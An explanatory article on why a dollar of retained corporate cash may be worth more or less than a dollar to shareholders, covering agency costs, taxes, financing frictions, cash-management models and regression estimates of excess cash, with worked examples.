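# Excess corporate cash and the market value of a retained dollar

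## Why a dollar inside a company may not be worth a dollar to its owners

Corporate cash is the money a company keeps in currency, bank deposits and securities it can sell at short notice, such as Treasury bills. It appears on the balance sheet as cash and marketable securities. The cash belongs to the company, and shareholders have a claim on it only through their shares. If they expected every retained dollar to reach them in full, one more dollar in the company's account would raise the market value of its shares by one dollar. Economists have tried for some twenty years to measure the actual increase, and they still disagree about how far it falls short of a dollar.

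In the United States, the board of directors decides how much of a company's earnings to keep, usually on a proposal from the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Shareholders elect the board but cannot themselves order a payout. The board can declare a dividend, which pays every shareholder the same amount per share. It can also buy back shares from those who wish to sell, which leaves the remaining shareholders owning a larger part of a company with less cash. If the whole firm is sold, the buyer pays shareholders for everything it owns, including its cash. Companies in the S&P 500 index paid $664.9 billion in dividends in the twelve months to September 2025, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain to $249.0 Billion*. Buybacks brought the total to $1.685 trillion and made up about 60% of it.

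### How much cash companies hold

American nonfinancial corporations held roughly $4.2 trillion in cash at the end of March 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States*. That total counts $2.4 trillion in currency and checkable deposits, about $0.7 trillion in other deposits and $1.1 trillion in money-market funds. The accounts also include a figure of $8.5 trillion for "total liquid assets", but $3.4 trillion of that is corporate shares, so it is a poor measure of cash. Currency and checkable deposits have kept growing. They were $2.75 trillion at the end of June 2026, a fifth more than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Checkable Deposits and Currency; Asset (Excluding Ereits), Level*, which omits listed property trusts.

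Most research on the value of cash concerns listed companies, whose shares have a daily price. Mauboussin and Callahan (2025), analysts at Morgan Stanley, estimate that US listed companies outside finance held nearly $2.5 trillion in cash at the end of 2024, about 4.7% of their market value. If investors valued each of those dollars at 80 cents, the discount would total about $500 billion, or just under 1% of market value.

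Corporate cash rose for decades relative to company size but has recently fallen. The median listed US firm held cash equal to 5.4% of total assets in 1990 and over 12% in 2003, according to Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* (2004). The median passed 20% in mid-2021, according to the Federal Reserve note *Corporate Cash Accumulation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025). St. Louis Fed economists, who give large firms more weight, find that the average ratio fell by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. Their *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) links the fall to higher spending on research and development, some of it on AI, and suggests that companies had built up at least part of the earlier cash to pay for later innovation.

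Japan is the other country where corporate cash is a long-running public issue. A Reuters report carried by Zawya puts Japanese companies' cash holdings at $1.8 trillion and traces the hoarding to the collapse of asset prices in the early 1990s and the deflation that followed. Bank of Japan data in Adnkronos' *Japan household assets hit record 2351 t yen at end Dec* (2026) show a far larger sum, 1,673 trillion yen, but that figure covers all corporate financial assets. The Reuters report also describes two companies that judge their cash needs differently. The tool maker Makita aims to hold cash equal to two to three months of sales and will use anything above that for investment and payouts. Toto, which makes toilets and materials for chip production, postponed plans to spend more of its cash because war in the Middle East had made the outlook uncertain.

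### The frictionless benchmark

A dollar inside a company would be worth a dollar to its owners if outside finance cost no more than the market rate of return, nobody paid tax and managers served the owners. The company could pay an extra dollar out to shareholders or use it to buy a Treasury bill. If the bill paid 4%, the company would have $1.04 next year, which would be worth exactly one dollar to shareholders today because they could have earned 4% themselves.

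If outside finance is costless, an extra retained dollar adds one dollar to market value whatever the company does with it, even if it funds a profitable project. Suppose a project costs one dollar and is worth $1.30. The company would have raised the money and started the project anyway, so the 30 cents of profit were already in the share price. The retained dollar only replaces a dollar from a bank or a new shareholder. This is an application of the Modigliani–Miller theorem, the standard result that financing choices do not affect a firm's value in a market without frictions.

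The marginal value of cash is the change in a company's market value from one more dollar of cash. The cash discount is the amount by which that value falls short of a dollar. In the benchmark, the marginal value is one dollar, so the discount is zero. When the benchmark's assumptions fail, financing frictions raise the marginal value, while taxes on payouts and agency costs lower it.

A financing friction is any cost that makes outside money more expensive than the company's own. Lenders and new shareholders know less about a project than its managers do, so they ask for compensation. The problem is worst for research, which is risky and leaves little that a lender can seize. If raising a dollar from outside costs a total of $1.15, a dollar the company already holds saves 15 cents whenever it would otherwise have to raise one. If the chance of that is one in three, the retained dollar is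 worth about $1.05. The premium shrinks as the company holds more cash, because it is less likely to need each additional dollar.

If shareholders pay 20% tax on dividends and a retained dollar must eventually be paid out as a dividend, it is worth 80 cents to them now, however honest the managers are. Paying it out sooner would not avoid this loss, because the same tax would just be due sooner. Buybacks usually lose less to tax, because sellers are taxed only on the amount above what they paid for their shares. The United States also levies a 1% excise tax on companies' net buybacks. S&P Global (2025) calculated that this tax reduced the operating earnings of S&P 500 firms by 0.36% in the third quarter of 2025. The right tax rate for any one company is hard to know, because its owners may include both taxable individuals and tax-exempt pension funds.

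Agency costs are the value owners lose because managers pursue aims other than the owners'. The term comes from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). If shareholders see a one-in-four chance that managers will spend a retained dollar on a project worth 60 cents, they will value that dollar at 90 cents, even while it is still in the bank.

A share price reflects only the net effect of these factors. A marginal value of 95 cents could belong to a company with serious waste and very costly outside finance, or to a well-run company whose owners pay a small tax. A discount alone is therefore not evidence of bad management, and much of the research is aimed at separating the causes.

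### Jensen's free cash flow argument

The American economist Michael Jensen made the best-known case that retaining cash encourages waste. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, calls Jensen's work on agency theory the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues first that a payout reduces the resources managers control and makes it more likely that they will later have to ask investors for money and submit to their scrutiny, both of which managers avoid by keeping the cash.

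Managers also gain from growth itself. Their pay tends to rise with sales, and firms that reward middle managers with promotions must keep creating new posts. Executives therefore have a reason to expand the firm beyond the size that is best for its owners. Competition normally discourages this, but it is weakest in businesses that earn unusually high returns, which also generate the most spare cash.

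Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash flow left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Much of his argument follows from this definition, because any further project must lose value. Managers who invest the money instead of paying it out or banking it will therefore destroy part of it.

A promise of higher dividends is a weak remedy, because the board can cut them again. Jensen prefers debt. If a company borrows to buy back shares, it must then pay out cash as interest, and creditors can take it to bankruptcy court if it does not. He accepts that debt has its own costs, including bankruptcy, and that it does little good at fast-growing firms, which have no free cash flow and regularly have to raise money from investors anyway. His argument applies mainly to mature companies with large cash flows and few prospects. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation,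 and Payouts* points out that such firms, which are in the payout phase of their life cycle, dominate the public stock markets by value and earnings.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and by 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. Demand for oil had meanwhile fallen and the industry needed to shrink, but it kept exploring heavily, at average returns below the cost of capital. It also bought companies in other industries. Mobil acquired a retailer, and Exxon acquired a maker of office equipment. Jensen cites a study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella of announcements between 1975 and 1981, which found that oil companies' share prices fell when they announced more spending on exploration and development, while other industrial companies' share prices rose when they announced more investment.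 That contrast is hard to explain unless investors thought oil companies in particular were wasting money. Still, this evidence comes from one industry in an exceptional decade, and Jensen himself attributes part of the failure of the acquisitions to bad luck.

Jensen also draws on more than a dozen studies of companies that changed their mix of debt and shares. Most moves towards debt raised share prices, by between 2.2% and 21.9% over two days, and most moves away from debt lowered them. This evidence is weaker, partly because interest is tax-deductible, which explains some of the gains, though Jensen notes that prices also rose in some exchanges with no tax effect. A buyback may also lead investors to conclude that managers think the shares are undervalued, which would raise the price even at a firm that wastes nothing.

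Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, finance economists at Michigan and Toronto, extended Jensen's argument about the flow of new money to the cash a firm has already built up. A Treasury bill in a company's account earns a fair return and wastes little, but "a dollar may not be worth a dollar" if managers might squander it later. On this view, a discount on idle cash reflects how investors expect managers to spend it.

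### How researchers measure governance

To test the argument, researchers need to know which managers could get away with waste. No one observes this directly, so they use stand-ins.

The most common measure of corporate governance is the index of Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick. It counts a company's defences against takeover, both in its own charter and in the law of its home state, on a scale from 0 to 24. A higher count means managers are better protected. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell built a shorter index from the same data, using only the six provisions they found mattered most for firm value. The two indices have a correlation of 74%. Neither measures whether shareholders monitor managers, and the longer index gives trivial and formidable provisions the same weight. The shorter index avoids much of that problem, but using it to explain firm value risks some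 circularity because Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell chose its provisions for their link to firm value. The underlying data also appeared only every two or three years, so researchers have to fill the gaps with old scores.

Other researchers look at who owns the shares. A blockholder (an investor with a large stake, usually 5% or more) has enough at risk to make monitoring the company worthwhile. The investor Kirk Kerkorian pressed Chrysler to pay out part of its almost $8 billion in cash and tried to take control of the company in 1995. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith add up all institutional stakes above 5% and, as an alternative, all stakes held by public pension funds, which tend to be more active. But a large stake shows only that an investor has a motive to intervene. Many never do, and some use their influence for goals other shareholders do not share.

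Studies across countries usually rely on a measure of investor protection, meaning the strength of shareholders' legal rights. This measure doesn't capture differences between companies within a country. Countries with weak protection also tend to have less developed capital markets, where outside finance is expensive and firms have a good reason to hold more cash. Comparisons between countries can easily confuse the effects of weak protection with those of costly finance.

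### Coefficients, residuals and interaction terms

Nearly all the statistical studies use regression, a method for finding the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. Suppose that data on many companies yield a formula in which cash, as a percentage of assets, equals 4 plus 2 times a risk score. The 2 is a coefficient, and it means that a company one point riskier holds, on average, extra cash equal to 2% of its assets. For a company with a risk score of 3, the formula predicts 10%. If the company holds 16%, the difference of 6 percentage points is its residual. Researchers in this field call the prediction the company's normal cash and a positive residual its excess cash.

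An interaction term lets the effect of one quantity depend on another. Suppose that in a second regression, each dollar of excess cash adds 0.60 + 0.30 × G dollars to market value, where G is 1 for a well-governed company and 0 for a poorly governed one. A dollar then adds 60 cents at the poorly governed company and 90 cents at the well-governed one. The 0.30 is the coefficient on the interaction of cash and governance, and it measures how much more market value each dollar of excess cash adds when a company is well governed.

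Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith use this design. They rank firms by each governance measure, give the top third a 1 and the bottom third a 0, and drop the middle third because it is unclear whether an index score of 15 differs meaningfully from 14. They report that poor governance lowers the market value of excess cash by up to one-half. The interaction also makes it easier to compare a company with its own past, because its cash changes a good deal from year to year while its governance score hardly changes. The researchers can therefore track how a company's value moves with its cash over time.

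The weakness of measuring excess cash as a residual is that the residual contains everything the first regression omits. If the company with 16% of its assets in cash expects to lose a costly lawsuit next year, it may need every dollar, but a researcher who doesn't know this would still record 6 points of excess.

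## What theory says about how much cash a firm needs

To say that a company holds excess cash, researchers need a standard for how much it should hold. The oldest models treat cash as an inventory, like flour in a bakery. Stocking flour ties up money, but a baker who buys too little at a time has to restock often.

### Baumol's square-root rule

Baumol (1952), in *The Transactions Demand for Cash*, assumes that a firm makes payments totaling T in a steady stream over the year and knows them in advance. The firm keeps its money in investments and withdraws the same amount, C, at even intervals. Each withdrawal costs a fixed broker's fee, b, and each dollar held as cash for a year costs i in lost interest.

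The firm makes T/C withdrawals, so it pays bT/C in fees. Its balance runs down evenly from C to zero and averages C/2, so it loses iC/2 in interest. The total cost is

bT/C + iC/2

Larger withdrawals save fees but lose more interest. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to C is zero, which means −bT/C² + i/2 = 0, and therefore

C = √(2bT/i)

Suppose a firm pays out $20 million a year, each withdrawal costs $50 and investments earn 5%. The formula gives withdrawals of $200,000, or 100 a year. The firm pays $5,000 in fees and loses another $5,000 in interest on its average balance of $100,000. Withdrawing either half or twice as much each time would raise its total cost from $10,000 to $12,500.

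If the firm's payments quadruple to $80 million, the best amount to withdraw each time only doubles. Large firms should therefore hold less cash relative to their size than small firms do, which is one reason researchers account for size when they predict a firm's normal cash holdings.

The balance in this example covers less than two days of payments, while Makita aims for two to three months of sales. Part of the gap comes from the assumption of perfect foresight, which fails even for households. *Financial innovation and transactions demand cash* (2009) documents household habits that contradict inventory models without a precautionary motive. In Baumol's model, people withdraw money only after they have spent the last withdrawal. The 2009 paper adds occasional chances to withdraw cheaply, such as when passing a cash machine, which give people a reason to top up while they still have money.

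### Miller and Orr's limits

Miller and Orr (1966), in *A Model of the Demand for Money by Firms*, assume that a firm's cash flows are entirely random. The cash balance drifts up and down from day to day, and the firm does nothing while the balance stays between two limits. When the balance reaches the upper limit, the firm buys enough securities to bring it down to a return point, and when it falls to the lower limit, the firm sells enough to bring it back up to the same point.

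Let z be the distance from the lower limit to the return point. In the best policy the upper limit lies 3z above the lower one. If the daily cash flow has variance σ², the balance takes on average 2z²/σ² days to travel from the return point to one of the limits. With a cost of b per transfer, the firm therefore spends bσ²/(2z²) a day on transfers. Its balance averages 4z/3 above the lower limit, which costs 4iz/3 a day in lost interest, where i is now a daily rate. The sum of the two costs is lowest when

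z³ = 3bσ²/(4i)

aCOWtancy's *Miller-Orr Model*, a set of notes for accountancy students, gives the example of a firm whose daily cash flow has a standard deviation of £2,000. Each transfer costs £50, the interest rate is 0.025% a day, and management sets a lower limit of £8,000. The return point is then £16,434 and the upper limit £33,303. The firm buys £16,869 of securities at the upper limit or sells £8,434 at the lower one, and makes a transfer about every 36 days. The return point is nearer the lower limit because the firm forgoes interest on every pound it holds in cash.

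In Miller and Orr's model, the amount of cash a firm holds depends on risk. If the standard deviation of its daily cash flow doubled, the gap between the upper and lower limits on its cash balance would widen by 59%. But management still has to choose the lower limit, so the model does not explain how large a safety margin the firm needs. Higson, Shinozawa and Tippett (2010), in *Organization size and the optimal investment in cash*, also criticise the model for assuming that the random cash flow has the same distribution every day, which means the firm's demand for cash never grows, although real organisations do. Miller and Orr also work out an extension in which the balance tends to drift in one direction.

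Neither model explains corporate cash as researchers usually measure it, which is the total of a firm's bank balances and securities. Both models mainly describe how a firm should divide its money between the two. A firm that sells a Treasury bill to top up its bank account has as much corporate cash as before. A theory of the total has to explain why the firm keeps money that it could return to shareholders.

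### Cash as a precaution

A firm that returns all its spare money may have to raise some of it again later, at a cost. It can hold cash to avoid this, but holding cash is also costly. The best amount to hold balances the cost of holding cash against the cost of raising money later.

Suppose that holding a dollar of cash for a year costs a firm one cent, and that raising a dollar from outside costs 15 cents. Another dollar of cash is worth holding as long as the chance of needing it during the year is above one in fifteen. If the firm's annual cash flow is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $10 million, it should hold about $15 million. If the standard deviation were $20 million, it should hold about $30 million. If instead outside finance cost 30 cents per dollar, with the standard deviation still at $10 million, the firm should hold about $18 million, because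 another dollar would then be worth holding until the chance of needing it fell to one in thirty.

Growth opportunities raise the best level of cash in two ways. First, if the firm plans to spend $5 million more than it expects to earn, it needs $20 million instead of $15 million. Second, a shortage does more harm at a firm with good projects. If the firm would have to abandon a project worth $1.30 for every dollar it costs, it would lose 30 cents for each dollar it is short, as much as it would lose by using the expensive outside finance. A young drug company can therefore have good reason to hold far more cash than a food company of the same size.

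Bolton, Chen and Wang (2024), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, use a simple model to show what another dollar is worth to a firm at different levels of cash. If one unit in the model is $100 million, the firm should ideally invest $30 million in a project. Each dollar invested adds less than the one before, and outside money costs a little over 9 cents per dollar.

If the firm has $30 million, another dollar of cash is worth $1. If it has less than about $23 million, it raises outside money, and another dollar is worth about $1.09 because it replaces some of that money. If it has $25 million, it invests all of it but raises no outside money, because the next dollar of investment would bring in $1.06 and an outside dollar would cost $1.09. The firm then gives up profitable investment without issuing shares, so its lack of share issues is not evidence that it has enough cash. Bolton and colleagues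 call a firm financially constrained whenever another dollar of cash is worth more than $1 to it.

### A payout barrier and a refinancing barrier

A firm that will operate beyond this year also has to decide when to raise money and when to pay it out. In *A Unified Theory of Tobin's q, Corporate Investment, Financing, and Risk Management*, Bolton, Chen and Wang model these decisions together with investment. The firm's revenue is random. Its cash earns one percentage point a year less than the market interest rate, a gap that represents the tax or agency costs of keeping cash inside the firm. When the firm issues shares, it pays 6% of the amount raised plus a fixed cost equal to 1% of its capital (its plant and equipment).

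Under the best policy, a firm with $1 billion of capital pays out any cash above about $190 million. It raises money only when its cash has run out, and then it raises about $60 million. Between these two levels it does neither, but it invests less as its cash shrinks and eventually starts to sell assets.

In the model, the firm raises money only when its cash runs out. Until then it can pay for any investment it wants, so raising money early would only bring forward the cost of issuing shares and leave the firm with more cash earning a below-market rate. This assumes that the cost of issuing shares never changes. If it did, the firm might raise money early, while finance was cheap.

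The marginal value of cash falls as the firm moves from the refinancing barrier to the payout barrier. At the payout barrier it is $1, because the firm is indifferent between keeping a dollar and paying it out. Just after a share issue it is $1.06, the cost of the last dollar raised. It is about $1.70 when the firm has no cash left. Most of the premium over $1 comes from the fixed issue cost. To raise $60 million, the firm pays $10 million in fixed costs and $3.6 million in proportional costs, which together are nearly 23% of the proceeds. An extra dollar of cash helps the firm delay these costs.

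These values also determine how much the firm invests. Its rule is

marginal cost of investing = marginal q / marginal value of cash

where marginal q is the increase in the firm's value, apart from its cash, from one more unit of capital. If a dollar of cash is worth $1.70, the firm should spend it on a machine only if the machine adds at least $1.70 of value. If the firm cannot raise outside money at all, it has to close when its cash runs out, and the last dollar is worth about $30. Such a firm delays payouts until it has $220 million, and when its cash is nearly gone it sells assets at an annual rate of more than 60% of its capital.

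In simulations, a firm that can issue shares rarely gets into such trouble. It holds $159 million on average, and its average marginal value of cash is only $1.006. But compared with a firm whose outside finance is free, it invests about 10% of its capital a year rather than 15%, and each dollar of its capital is worth about 5% less. Financing frictions can therefore do a firm considerable harm even when its marginal value of cash is close to one dollar, because the firm avoids emergencies by holding cash and investing less.

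The barriers also make it harder to define a normal level of cash. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the best policy is to keep cash within a range, whereas they note that much empirical research looks for a single target level. Two otherwise identical firms could hold $80 million and $180 million because the first had a run of bad luck, and both would be following the best policy. A regression that predicted $159 million for both would classify $21 million of the luckier firm's cash as excess.

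The model suits mature firms best and start-ups worst, because it treats a small firm as a scaled-down version of a large one. Firms can also use hedging as a substitute for some of their cash. In an extension of the model, a firm that uses futures contracts to protect itself against movements in the wider market holds less cash and pays out sooner.

In this model, an additional dollar of retained cash is never worth less than one dollar, because the firm pays out any cash beyond what it needs and shareholders pay no tax on the payout. It can be worth less if managers refuse to pay out the excess.

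### Managers who hoard and managers who spend

Agency models make opposite predictions about how much cash poorly governed firms hold. Some predict that they hold too much. Managers have their jobs and much of their wealth tied to a single company, while shareholders can spread their money over hundreds. Managers therefore want to hold more cash against bad years than the owners do. Holding cash also lets them avoid the scrutiny that Jensen described. Managers with strong takeover defences can keep the extra cash even if shareholders object.

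Another view is that poorly governed firms hold too little cash because their managers spend it as soon as it arrives. A manager who wants to run a larger company gains much more from buying a competitor than from holding Treasury bills. A large balance may also attract an investor who demands that the firm pay out its cash, as Kirk Kerkorian did at Chrysler, and managers can avoid that demand by spending the cash first.

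Suppose two poorly governed firms each receive $100 million they do not need, and one banks it while the other spends it on a business worth $70 million. Judged by excess cash, the firm that kept the money looks worse, although it has so far lost almost nothing and the buyer has lost $30 million. A well-governed firm that paid the $100 million to its shareholders would show the same low balance as the buyer. The amount of cash a firm holds is therefore weak evidence about its governance unless researchers also know what it did with the rest.

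The size of the discount depends on what investors expect managers to do with the cash. If managers hold a dollar for ten years, earning one percentage point less than the market rate, and then pay it out, it is worth about 90 cents today, before any payout tax. If they will spend it next month on something worth 70 cents, it is worth about 70 cents. Its value can also fall to 70 cents under a manager who only holds cash, if investors expect a successor to spend it on similarly poor projects.

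Myers and Rajan (1998), in *The Paradox of Liquidity*, explain why cash in particular raises this problem. Lenders usually prefer liquid assets as security because they can sell them quickly at a good price. But managers can also sell them quickly, so a firm with liquid assets finds it harder to commit to a particular course of action. It can therefore sometimes raise less outside money than a firm whose assets are hard to sell.

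The amount a lender can count on recovering from an asset depends on how easily managers can divert it, as well as on its sale price. Suppose a factory would fetch $60 million in a forced sale, but managers could strip out $10 million before the lender took possession, leaving $50 million. Treasury bills worth $100 million would sell for their full value, but if managers could move $80 million of them before the lender acted, the lender could count on only $20 million. If a bank held the bills and released them only with the lender's consent, they would be better security than the factory.

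*Banking and Commerce*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, applies the argument to banks. A firm that held only cash and government securities would struggle to raise money because its managers could easily expropriate those assets. Illiquid loans help tie managers to the firm, since managers who left would give up future profits.

The precautionary case for holding cash is weaker when investors distrust a firm's managers. The firm holds cash to avoid depending on outside finance, but a large balance can make outside investors more reluctant to fund the firm. It might then need even more cash, and researchers could easily mistake this response to costly finance for hoarding.

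### What one more dollar should be worth

In *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash*, Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020) combine financing frictions, agency costs and taxes. They derive limits for the marginal value of cash in three situations and use those limits to judge published estimates.

When a firm is raising money, an extra dollar of its own replaces money from investors. If issue costs take a share c of what investors put in, the firm has to raise 1/(1−c) dollars to have one dollar to spend. Suppose its next project will be worth V dollars to shareholders for each dollar invested. The gain is V − 1/(1−c) if the firm uses outside money and V if it already has the extra dollar, so the extra dollar is worth 1/(1−c), whatever V is. That is $1.09 with issue costs of 8% and $1 with no issue costs. Governance does not affect this value, because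 the firm would carry out the same project, with the same waste, either way.

A firm may also have projects that it cannot fund from its own cash and that are not good enough to justify the cost of outside money. An extra dollar then goes into one of these projects, and its value is what the project is worth to shareholders after waste and tax. That value must exceed what shareholders would get if the firm paid the dollar out, which is 85 cents if they pay 15% tax. The upper limit is again 1/(1−c), but researchers can't observe the issue cost c at a firm that issues nothing. It may be well above 8%, since high issue costs could be why the firm doesn't raise outside money.

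A firm with excess cash has already funded every worthwhile project, so its managers can do no better with another dollar than pay it out. That dollar is worth at most one dollar minus the payout tax, or 85 cents at a 15% rate, and less if managers would waste part of it.

| The firm's situation | Value of one more dollar | If governance improves | If outside finance gets cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
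| It is raising money | $1.00 to about $1.09 | No change | Value falls |
| It has unfunded projects but raises no money | Above about $0.85 | Value rises | No change, unless the firm starts to raise money |
| It has excess cash | At most about $0.85 | Value rises | No change |

The two right-hand columns assume that the firm stays in the same situation.

The $1.09 limit is uncertain because it depends on the assumed cost of raising money. Halford and colleagues use an average cost of 6% to 8% for share issues by listed companies, including the effect on the share price. Debt costs only about 1.5%, which would put the limit at $1.02. Bolton and colleagues' journal article cites much higher costs. One study found fees of 9% for share issues by listed companies, and another found that companies' market value fell by 31% of the amount they were raising. If that whole fall were a cost of raising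 money, the limit would be $1.45, but some of it probably reflects bad news that investors would have learned anyway. Fixed costs can also lift the value of a retained dollar above the limit for a while, as they do in Bolton and colleagues' model when cash runs out. Their simulated average of $1.006 suggests that this should have little effect on an average across many firms.

The limit of 85 cents depends on the tax rate. Between 1972 and 2017, the top American tax rate ranged from 15% to 70% on dividends and from 15% to 28% on gains from buybacks. A dollar that the firm would eventually pay out as a dividend was worth 30 cents to a shareholder taxed at 70% and a full dollar to a tax-exempt pension fund. A value of 85 cents to the fund would have reflected a loss other than tax.

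Taxes and debt can both lower the value shareholders place on a retained dollar, so a value below one dollar does not prove waste. Michael Faulkender and Rong Wang, whose framework Halford and colleagues extend, point out that extra cash at some heavily indebted firms goes to the lenders. If a firm owes $100 million and has only $80 million in assets, another dollar mostly makes the lenders' claim safer, so shareholders may value it at very little. To find waste, a researcher has to show that the value is lower than taxes and debt can explain.

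A marginal value of cash above one dollar can be a sign of hardship. Suppose a firm has a project worth $1.15 for every dollar invested, there is no tax or waste, and issue costs are 8% of the amount raised. Each dollar it raises to invest costs $1.09, so the firm goes ahead, and an extra dollar of its own cash is worth the $1.09 it saves. If issue costs rise to 20%, outside money costs $1.25 per dollar invested and the firm drops the project. It could still invest an extra dollar of its own in the project, so that dollar is worth $1.15. The marginal value of cash has risen by 6 cents, but shareholders have lost the 6 cents of profit on every dollar the firm would have invested.

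This affects how researchers should interpret differences between firms. If better governance goes with a rise in the marginal value of cash from 60 to 70 cents, managers are probably wasting less. Halford and colleagues argue that a rise from $1.20 to $1.30 could instead mean that firms with strong governance find outside finance harder to obtain, which would probably make them worth less. Researchers who measure the difference accurately but get the level wrong could mistake one explanation for the other.

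## What regressions on cash holdings show

Models of cash management identify the features that should make a company hold more cash, but Pinkowitz, Stulz and Williamson (2013) point out in *Is there a U.S high cash holdings puzzle after the financial crisis?* that none is good enough to predict how much a particular company should hold. Researchers instead predict a company's normal cash from what companies with similar characteristics hold. Most evidence on excess cash depends on this method, which comes from *The Determinants and Implications of Corporate Cash Holdings* by Opler, Pinkowitz and colleagues (1997).

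### How researchers estimate normal cash

Researchers divide a company's cash by some measure of its size, because the dollar amount alone is a poor guide to whether the company has too much. Apple held $51 billion in 2010, more than any other American industrial company, but this was 34% of its assets, down from 59% in 2006.

Dividing a firm's cash by its total assets understates increases in cash, because total assets include the cash. If a firm with $100 million in factories and $100 million in cash triples its cash, the ratio rises only from 50% to 75%. Dividing by assets net of cash makes the ratio triple too, from 100% to 300%, but it gives enormous figures for young companies that own little except cash. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith divide by sales, because a firm that does more business needs more cash for its daily payments. They get similar results on the value of cash when they divide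 by assets net of cash.

A few firms have extremely high cash ratios, whatever the denominator. In Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's sample of 1,958 listed US firms between 1990 and 2003, the average firm held cash equal to 23% of sales and the median firm 5%. A regression on the raw ratios would mostly fit those few firms. Researchers therefore predict the natural logarithm of the ratio, so that a rise from 5% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

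The predictors represent reasons a firm might need cash. Large firms can spread the costs of managing cash over more business and can usually raise money more easily. A bond rating also indicates access to lenders. Noncash working capital, such as inventories and unpaid customer bills minus short-term debts, can partly replace cash because the firm can turn it into cash fairly quickly. Cash flow has no clear predicted effect, since a profitable firm can save more but also needs savings less. Some versions of the regression add research spending, capital expenditure, debt and whether the firm pays a dividend.

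Investment opportunities are harder to measure. Researchers usually use the market-to-book ratio, a firm's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets, because investors pay more for a firm with good projects ahead of it. But they also pay for its cash, so the ratio partly depends on the cash it is supposed to predict. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith predict each firm's ratio from its past sales growth and its research spending, then use that prediction in the cash regression.

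Firms with better investment opportunities hold more cash when the actual ratio is used, as most earlier studies found, but less when the predicted ratio is used. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith suggest that such firms spend their cash before it can build up. Their method assumes that research spending affects cash only through investment opportunities, which is doubtful because research is also hard to finance from outside. However, they report that their results hold when they use sales growth alone.

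The regression also includes year effects and firm effects. A year effect shifts the prediction for all firms in the same year, for example because interest rates have changed. A firm effect is a constant for each firm that captures how far its cash tends to lie above or below what its other characteristics predict. With firm effects included, the other coefficients depend only on how each firm changes over time.

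### One firm's normal cash

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith's main regression gives the formula

ln(cash/sales) = 0.54 − 0.43 ln(A) + 0.24F − 0.79W − 0.12M − 0.02G − 0.39B

where A is assets net of cash, in millions of dollars at 2000 prices. F is cash flow and W is working capital other than cash, both as shares of A. M is the market-to-book ratio. G is 24 minus the number of takeover defences, so a higher G means less protected managers, and B is the share of the company that large institutional blockholders own. A bond rating has no measurable effect. The formula also needs a year effect, which is set to zero here.

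Suppose a company has sales of $1 billion, other assets of $1 billion and cash of $150 million. Its cash flow and its working capital are each 10% of those other assets, its market-to-book ratio is 1.5, it has nine takeover defences and blockholders own 10% of it. The formula gives

0.54 − 2.97 + 0.02 − 0.08 − 0.18 − 0.30 − 0.04 ≈ −3.0

A natural logarithm of −3.0 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.05, so the company's normal cash is 5% of sales, or $50 million, and its excess cash is $100 million. As a check, the whole sample's median values also give a prediction of about 5% of sales, which matches the actual median.

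The table shows how the answer changes with the company's characteristics and the method. The last two rows use coefficients from Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, who ran a separate regression for each year, without firm effects, and averaged the results. Those coefficients describe differences between firms rather than changes within them. The company is assumed to have no bond rating.

| Case | Normal cash | Excess cash |
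|---|---|---|
| The company as described | $50 million | $100 million |
| Sales are $3 billion | $149 million | $1 million |
| Other assets are $500 million | $67 million | $83 million |
| Working capital is 30% of other assets | $42 million | $108 million |
| Market-to-book ratio is 3 | $41 million | $109 million |
| Yearly regressions, company as described | $29 million | $121 million |
| Yearly regressions, market-to-book ratio is 3 | $55 million | $95 million |

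The choice of denominator matters most for firms whose sales are unusually high or low for their assets. A retailer with $150 million of cash, $3 billion of sales and $1 billion of other assets has almost no excess cash when normal cash is a share of sales. If normal cash were instead set at 5% of net assets, the same retailer would have $100 million of excess cash.

The two sets of coefficients also imply different economies of scale. With the main formula, a firm that doubles its sales and assets needs 48% more cash, close to the 41% that Baumol's square-root rule predicts. With the yearly regressions, a firm twice as large as another needs 86% more. Baumol's rule covers only cash for payments, so comparing the estimates with it doesn't show which is right for total cash.

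The logarithms add another uncertainty. Converting the prediction back into dollars gives roughly the median cash holding among similar firms. The average is higher because a few firms hold a great deal. If the logarithmic residuals were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, similar firms would hold $82 million on average, and this firm's excess cash would be $68 million instead of $100 million.

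### Why American firms came to hold more cash

Opler and colleagues studied data on listed US firms from 1971 to 1994. As the precautionary theory predicts, firms with strong growth opportunities and riskier cash flows held more cash relative to their assets, while large firms and those with credit ratings held less.

Opler and colleagues also found that large changes in a firm's excess cash came mainly from operating losses. Much of the movement in excess cash may therefore have little to do with managers' decisions about how much to keep. This fits the role of bad luck in Bolton and colleagues' model. An extension of that model predicts that firms use hedging as a substitute for cash, but Opler and colleagues found no evidence that they do.

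Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash than They Used To?*, report that the average ratio of cash to assets at US industrial firms rose from 10.5% in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. They attribute the increase mainly to riskier cash flows, higher research spending, smaller inventories and fewer unpaid customer bills. They find no consistent evidence that agency problems contributed.

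Smaller inventories matter because they leave a firm with fewer assets it can quickly turn into cash. In the formula above, a firm that cuts its working capital from 30% to 10% of its other assets needs 17% more cash. That is small compared with a doubling, so inventories could explain only part of the increase.

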